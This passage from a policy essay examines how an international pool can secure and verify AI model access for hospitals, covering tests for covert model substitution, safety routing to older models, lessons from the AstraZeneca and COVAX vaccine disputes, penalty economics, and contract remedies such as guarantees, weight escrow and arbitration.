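But the method missed the substitute that a pool should worry about most, the previous version of a model running on the developer's own platform. In tests with long answers, it detected this substitute at most 7 per cent of the time, even when the old version wrote a quarter of the answers. It usually detected the same old version on another company's servers. Compression is also difficult to detect consistently. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), the test identified a heavily compressed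 copy of one small model on 42 per cent of requests with one kind of prompt, but on only 6 per cent with another, close to the rate of false alarms.

Many of these tests need the genuine model's weights, which a pool will not have for a restricted model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) instead compares a reseller's service with a reference service, including for closed models such as Claude and GPT. A pool's manager could compare the answers the hospitals receive with those a paying customer receives. This could reveal that a developer gave the pool a worse model, but not that it quietly weakened the model for everyone.

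A regulator that already has the weights can check more directly. Using the method in *DiFR* (2025), it can rerun requests with the agreed model and settings, then judge whether any differences in the outputs are small enough to be numerical noise.

If outsiders cannot have the weights, the developer has to prove which model it ran. In Guo and colleagues' system, the developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a fingerprint of the model that it cannot change later. The auditor picks a random sample of answers, and the developer proves how closely they fit the committed model without revealing the weights. The process reduced the service's capacity by only about 1 per cent. However, the system assumes that a cheating company substitutes at least 10 per cent of answers and cannot recognise the auditor's requests. The manager should therefore send its tests through ordinary hospital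 accounts.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes testing secret weights inside trusted hardware, which certifies the score and ties it to the exact weights the server loads. A pool could use this to require a minimum score for finding flaws. Both approaches need the developer's cooperation, so the contract or statute has to require that cooperation from the start.

### From a suspicious result to a breach

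The manager should not treat one failed test as proof of a breach. In one of Mei and colleagues' harder cases, an audit detected 10 per cent substitution about a third of the time, and the highest false-alarm rate for an honest service was 3.5 per cent. At those rates, twelve independent audits a year would have about a 99 per cent chance of detecting that substitution at least once, but also about a 35 per cent chance of wrongly flagging that honest service at least once.

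A sensible contract would let the manager run a second test after a failure and inspect the developer's logs after repeated failures. If the developer withheld the logs, the contract could presume a breach.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 24 services run by unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, the accuracy of one Google model fell from about 84 per cent on the official service to about 37 per cent on the resellers' services. They also caution that a match with another model supports a suspicion of substitution but does not prove substitution or intent. A contract claim usually does not need proof of intent, but a fine under the AI Act requires intention or negligence, so the Commission would need more than a statistical test.

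### Requests that a developer sends to a weaker model

Developers also substitute models openly, as a safeguard. When a user asks Fable 5 about certain sensitive topics, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says this happens in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average and sometimes affects harmless requests. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar system that sends high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to GPT-5.2. Users may not have known about the switch at first, since a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, mentioned plans to add notices.

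The average across all customers is a poor guide for hospitals, because searching for flaws resembles the requests that these safeguards target. Under Anthropic's guidance for Opus 5 and 5.5, users can scan source code for flaws, but an older model may handle scans of compiled programs and penetration testing. A hospital often has only the compiled program that runs an infusion pump, because the manufacturer keeps the source code. The hospital could therefore get the older, weaker model when it checks some of its most important equipment.

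The contract should count only tokens from the promised model towards the quota and require the developer to label every answer from another model. The manager can also test the service by submitting programs with flaws known only to the manager and measuring how many the model finds. These tests would expose both refusals and weak models, but the manager would need new programs each time so that the developer could not recognise them.

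### The EU's case against AstraZeneca

Proving that a company delivered too little does not help if the company never promised a quantity. In August 2020, the European Commission ordered 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca. The company had to make "best reasonable efforts" to deliver them between December 2020 and June 2021, according to Fortune (2021). In January 2021, it announced that it would fall short. By June, it had delivered about a third of the doses (Euronews, 2021).

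The Commission started the contract's dispute procedure on 19 March and sued in Brussels in April. The company's lawyer argued that it owed the EU its best reasonable efforts, not the full quantity, the German broadcaster DW reported.

On 18 June, a judge in emergency proceedings found that AstraZeneca had apparently fallen short even of that standard. The European Commission's *Belgian Court orders AstraZeneca to deliver vaccine doses to the EU* (2021) quotes the ruling at length but is one side's account. The contract listed the factories that would supply the EU, but AstraZeneca had reserved the most productive one, Oxford Biomedica's plant in Britain, for the UK. The judge held that a diligent company facing such delays would not have done this. AstraZeneca had also promised that it had no obligations that conflicted with the EU contract, but its commitments to the UK did conflict with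 it.

The judge ordered the company to deliver 50 million doses in three instalments by 27 September and to pay €10 for each dose it failed to deliver, up to a total of €500 million. The penalty per dose was more than five times the price, which was €1.78 according to a list that a Belgian minister briefly published.

The order probably added little to the EU's supply. The Commission had asked for 90 million doses by the end of June. The judge ordered 50 million, of which AstraZeneca had already delivered more than 40 million. DW reported that the company could easily meet the order, and that the EU had wanted the €10 penalty to apply for every day of delay. Both sides claimed victory, and in September they settled on a timetable that ran until March 2022, nine months after the original deadline.

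An AI pool should ask for a fixed quantity by a fixed date. AstraZeneca had good reason not to guarantee output from factories that had never made the vaccine, and it might have charged more or refused to sign if the EU had insisted. A developer with a finished model and working data centres can predict its capacity much better. If the developer still insists on an efforts clause, the contract should name the data centres it must use, because the list of factories in AstraZeneca's contract helped the Commission win.

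The contract also needs a rule for shortages. For example, if the developer loses a tenth of its capacity, it could cut every customer's supply by a tenth, including the pool's. Regular capacity reports would also help. An EU lawyer complained that the Commission could not fully understand the delays until mid-March from the information AstraZeneca gave it.

Any penalty should exceed the price and grow each day. The AstraZeneca order came about five months after the company announced the shortfall, so the contract should also let the manager go to an emergency judge or arbitrator immediately.

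### When the home state stops deliveries

A company may also fail to deliver because its government forbids it. The COVAX vaccine pool relied on the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. In February 2021, the World Health Organization expected the institute to supply 240 million doses in the first half of the year, according to Fortune (2021).

When India halted exports in March, COVAX had received 28 million doses and expected another 40 million that month, according to Gavi. Gavi had signed a supply contract with the institute that included money to expand production, but the institute also had commitments to the Indian government.

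By 10 May, COVAX was 150 million doses behind schedule, and the gap would probably reach 190 million the next month (Jerving, 2021, *India crisis puts COVAX 150 million doses behind schedule*). The Serum Institute then said it would not resume exports until around the end of the year (SCMP, *Serum Institute's vaccine export halt a 'nightmare' blow to Covax plan*). By 21 September, India was considering an earlier restart (Ravelo, 2021, *Gavi seeks clarity as India eyes resuming export of COVID-19 jabs*). Exports to COVAX resumed in late November.

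Gavi could not have enforced its contract against India, which had not signed it. The Serum Institute could have argued that its government had stopped the exports. Two common contract clauses strengthen this defence. A force-majeure clause can excuse the company because of the ban, and a compliance-with-law clause lets it stop deliveries that would be illegal. Under either clause, the customer does not get the goods and usually receives no compensation.

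After the US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026, Solicitors Journal (2026) described how AI companies' standard terms shift the risk of losing access to customers. Many companies reserve the right to suspend a service when the law requires it, and some can change the list of countries they serve during the contract. The terms often treat a government order as force majeure but still require the customer to pay.

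A pool cannot reasonably demand that a developer break its home state's law, but it can negotiate who bears the loss if that law blocks access. Solicitors Journal suggests making the provider responsible for export permits and requiring it to give notice of a disruption, try to overcome it and resume quickly. The customer could also pay less, or leave without penalty, if the promised model becomes unavailable. A pool could also require the developer to keep serving any users the ban does not cover and to make up the missed tokens later.

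These terms would not help a hospital search its software during the ban, so the pool should have suppliers in more than one country. A treaty could also require each party to let its companies export to the pool. Under such a treaty, India would have been obliged to other governments to allow exports, though it might have broken that obligation during a deadly wave of infections.

### Would a fine be enough?

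A company that can supply the pool but would rather not can compare the cost of doing so with the expected penalty for refusing. The developer in the earlier example forgoes $292 million a year by supplying the pool. Its annual revenue is $18.25 billion, so a fine capped at 3 per cent of revenue cannot exceed $547.5 million. If only money matters, refusing is cheaper when the chance of the maximum fine is below 292 ÷ 547.5, or about 53 per cent.

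The table shows how other penalties change the result. The large market is the bloc in the earlier example, where the developer makes $1,095 million a year in profit.

| Consequence of refusing for one year | Cost to the developer if caught | Refusal pays if the chance of being caught is below |
|---|---|---|
| Half the maximum fine | $273.75 million | 100 per cent: it pays even if a fine is certain |
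| Maximum fine | $547.5 million | 53 per cent |
| Maximum fine, plus supplying the missed tokens later | $839.5 million | 35 per cent |
| Daily penalty of $3.2 million for the whole year | $1,168 million | 25 per cent |
| Maximum fine, plus a year's exclusion from the large market | $1,642.5 million | 18 per cent |

Most developers would probably deliver less than their full share before they refused outright. A developer that delivered 80 per cent of its share would save $58.4 million. If the regulator imposed the maximum fine, this would pay only if the chance of being caught was below about 11 per cent. But a regulator would be unlikely to impose the maximum for such a small breach. If it reduced the fine in proportion to the shortfall, the threshold would return to 53 per cent, and a small shortfall is harder to detect.

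The 53 per cent threshold also holds only if each year of refusal brings a separate fine. A single maximum fine after three years would leave the developer $328.5 million ahead.

Damage to its reputation could matter more than the fine to a company that sells to hospitals and governments. It would matter less if the company's home government and main customers saw the duty to share as foreign interference. Exclusion from a market would deter the company more, if it believed the threat.

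### Choosing a remedy

Each remedy has different advantages for the pool.

| Remedy | What it gives the pool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit or bank guarantee | Money within days | Ties up the developer's funds and does not provide access |
| Daily penalty | A growing reason for the developer to deliver | Courts may refuse to enforce an excessive one |
| Third-party custody of the weights | A way to keep the service running | Creates another copy that someone could steal |
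| Arbitration | A decision that most countries' courts will enforce | Ordinary cases can take more than a year |
| Exclusion from a market or public contracts | Strong pressure on a company with large sales there | Existing customers lose the service too |

A guarantee worth three months of the set-aside would be $73 million. The bank would pay when the manager presented an independent auditor's certificate of a shortfall, and the developer could dispute the payment afterwards. The pool could use the money to buy access from another developer, if one had a comparable model.

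A daily penalty is more likely to be enforceable if it is set by statute than by contract. English courts will not enforce a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the customer's legitimate interest, and American courts generally expect the amount to be a reasonable estimate of the loss. The manager could defend a high contractual penalty by pointing out that a cyberattack can cost a hospital far more than the tokens that might have prevented it.

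Software customers already use a form of third-party custody called escrow, in which a neutral company holds a program's source code and releases it if the supplier stops maintaining the program. For a pool, the custodian would need the weights, enough chips to run them and each new version of the model. Third-party custody is the only remedy in the table that could keep hospitals supplied during a dispute. If the custodian were in the developer's home state, the weights would not have to cross a border, but that state's government could still forbid the custodian to serve foreign hospitals.

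Arbitration suits a dispute between an international pool and a foreign company. More than 170 states have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with limited exceptions. A court can refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its country's public policy, as might happen during an export ban. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, an emergency arbitrator normally decides within 15 days of receiving the file, though courts in some countries won't enforce an emergency order.

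A bank guarantee and an emergency arbitrator would be the most useful combination for the hospitals, along with custody of the weights if the developer agrees. Exclusion should be the last resort because it may deprive hospitals of the model they need.

### Who can bring the claim

If the duty comes from a statute, the regulator normally enforces it. The hospitals can complain to the regulator, but they can sue the developer only if the law gives them that right.

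If the duty comes from a contract, the pool's manager can sue if it has legal personality, meaning that it can hold rights and bring claims in its own name. An international organisation usually has this under its founding treaty, but a state outside the treaty may not have to recognise it. In the United States, a 1945 law lets an international organisation sue if the country participates in it and the President has designated it. The President can revoke the designation. A pool can reduce this risk by having an ordinary legal entity sign its contracts, as when Gavi, a Swiss foundation, signed with the Serum Institute.

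The developer may also worry that it might be unable to sue a manager that leaked its secrets or did not pay, because international organisations are often immune from lawsuits. An arbitration clause, like the one in WHO's flu contracts, gives both sides somewhere to bring a claim.

The contract could also let hospitals claim directly as beneficiaries. But a regional hospital network could seldom afford a long case against a large developer, and hundreds of separate claims could produce conflicting decisions. It would be better for the manager to claim on behalf of all the hospitals, and for an independent panel to hear their complaints if the manager failed to act.

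### Companies that move, divide or fail

A developer can move its registered office abroad much more easily than its data centres and staff. Such a move could end the developer's duty under a statute that applies only to companies registered in the country. Seabed mining companies have already found a way round a treaty through a state that did not join it. A duty based on sales would still apply wherever the developer kept selling, and a contract would normally remain in force after the move. The home state could also extend its statute to models that the developer trained there before leaving, and keep the deposit until the developer supplies what it owes.

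The manager also has to make sure the contract binds the right company, because the law usually treats a subsidiary as separate from its parent. AstraZeneca signed its contract with the Commission through its Swedish subsidiary, AstraZeneca AB, which was a substantial business. A less cooperative developer might sign through a subsidiary that has no money or chips, or transfer its flaw-finding model to another company in the group. A guarantee from the parent would protect against an empty subsidiary, and the contract could forbid the developer to transfer the weights unless the recipient accepts the same duty.

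A statute can bind the whole corporate group directly. Under EU competition law, for example, authorities presume that a parent controls a subsidiary it wholly owns and can fine the parent for the subsidiary's violations.

A fine or penalty has little effect on a company that cannot pay. If a developer went bankrupt owing the pool $292 million and ordinary creditors received ten cents on the dollar, the pool would get $29.2 million and no more tokens. If the pool held a bank guarantee, the bank would still pay.

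In the United States, a bankrupt company can generally abandon a burdensome contract and leave the other side with a claim for damages. An exception lets licensees of the company's intellectual property keep using it, but does not require the company to keep its servers running. Hospitals with only hosted access could therefore lose the service. They would have a better chance of keeping it if a custodian already held the weights and had a licence to run them. A buyer of the bankrupt company's model might also take it free of the old contract, so a statute should apply to whoever operates the model.

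### Developers that publish their weights

A developer that publishes its weights has already given the pool a copy of the model. The pool can keep using that copy if the developer moves or goes bankrupt, and a later export ban can't erase it. The manager can also check other companies' services more easily by comparing them with the genuine version.

Hospitals without their own chips would still need someone to host the model. Requiring the developer to reserve hosted capacity would not help if the developer ran no servers for customers. The pool could instead ask the developer for money, or require the cloud companies that host the model to reserve some capacity.

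After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't stop people from misusing copies or report incidents on computers it can't see. A licence may forbid misuse, but enforcing it against anonymous users is nearly impossible. Fining the developer for failing to do any of these things would be unfair. The law should impose the developer's duties before publication, when it still controls the weights. For example, the law could require the developer to test the model for dangerous abilities and give the pool access a few weeks early.
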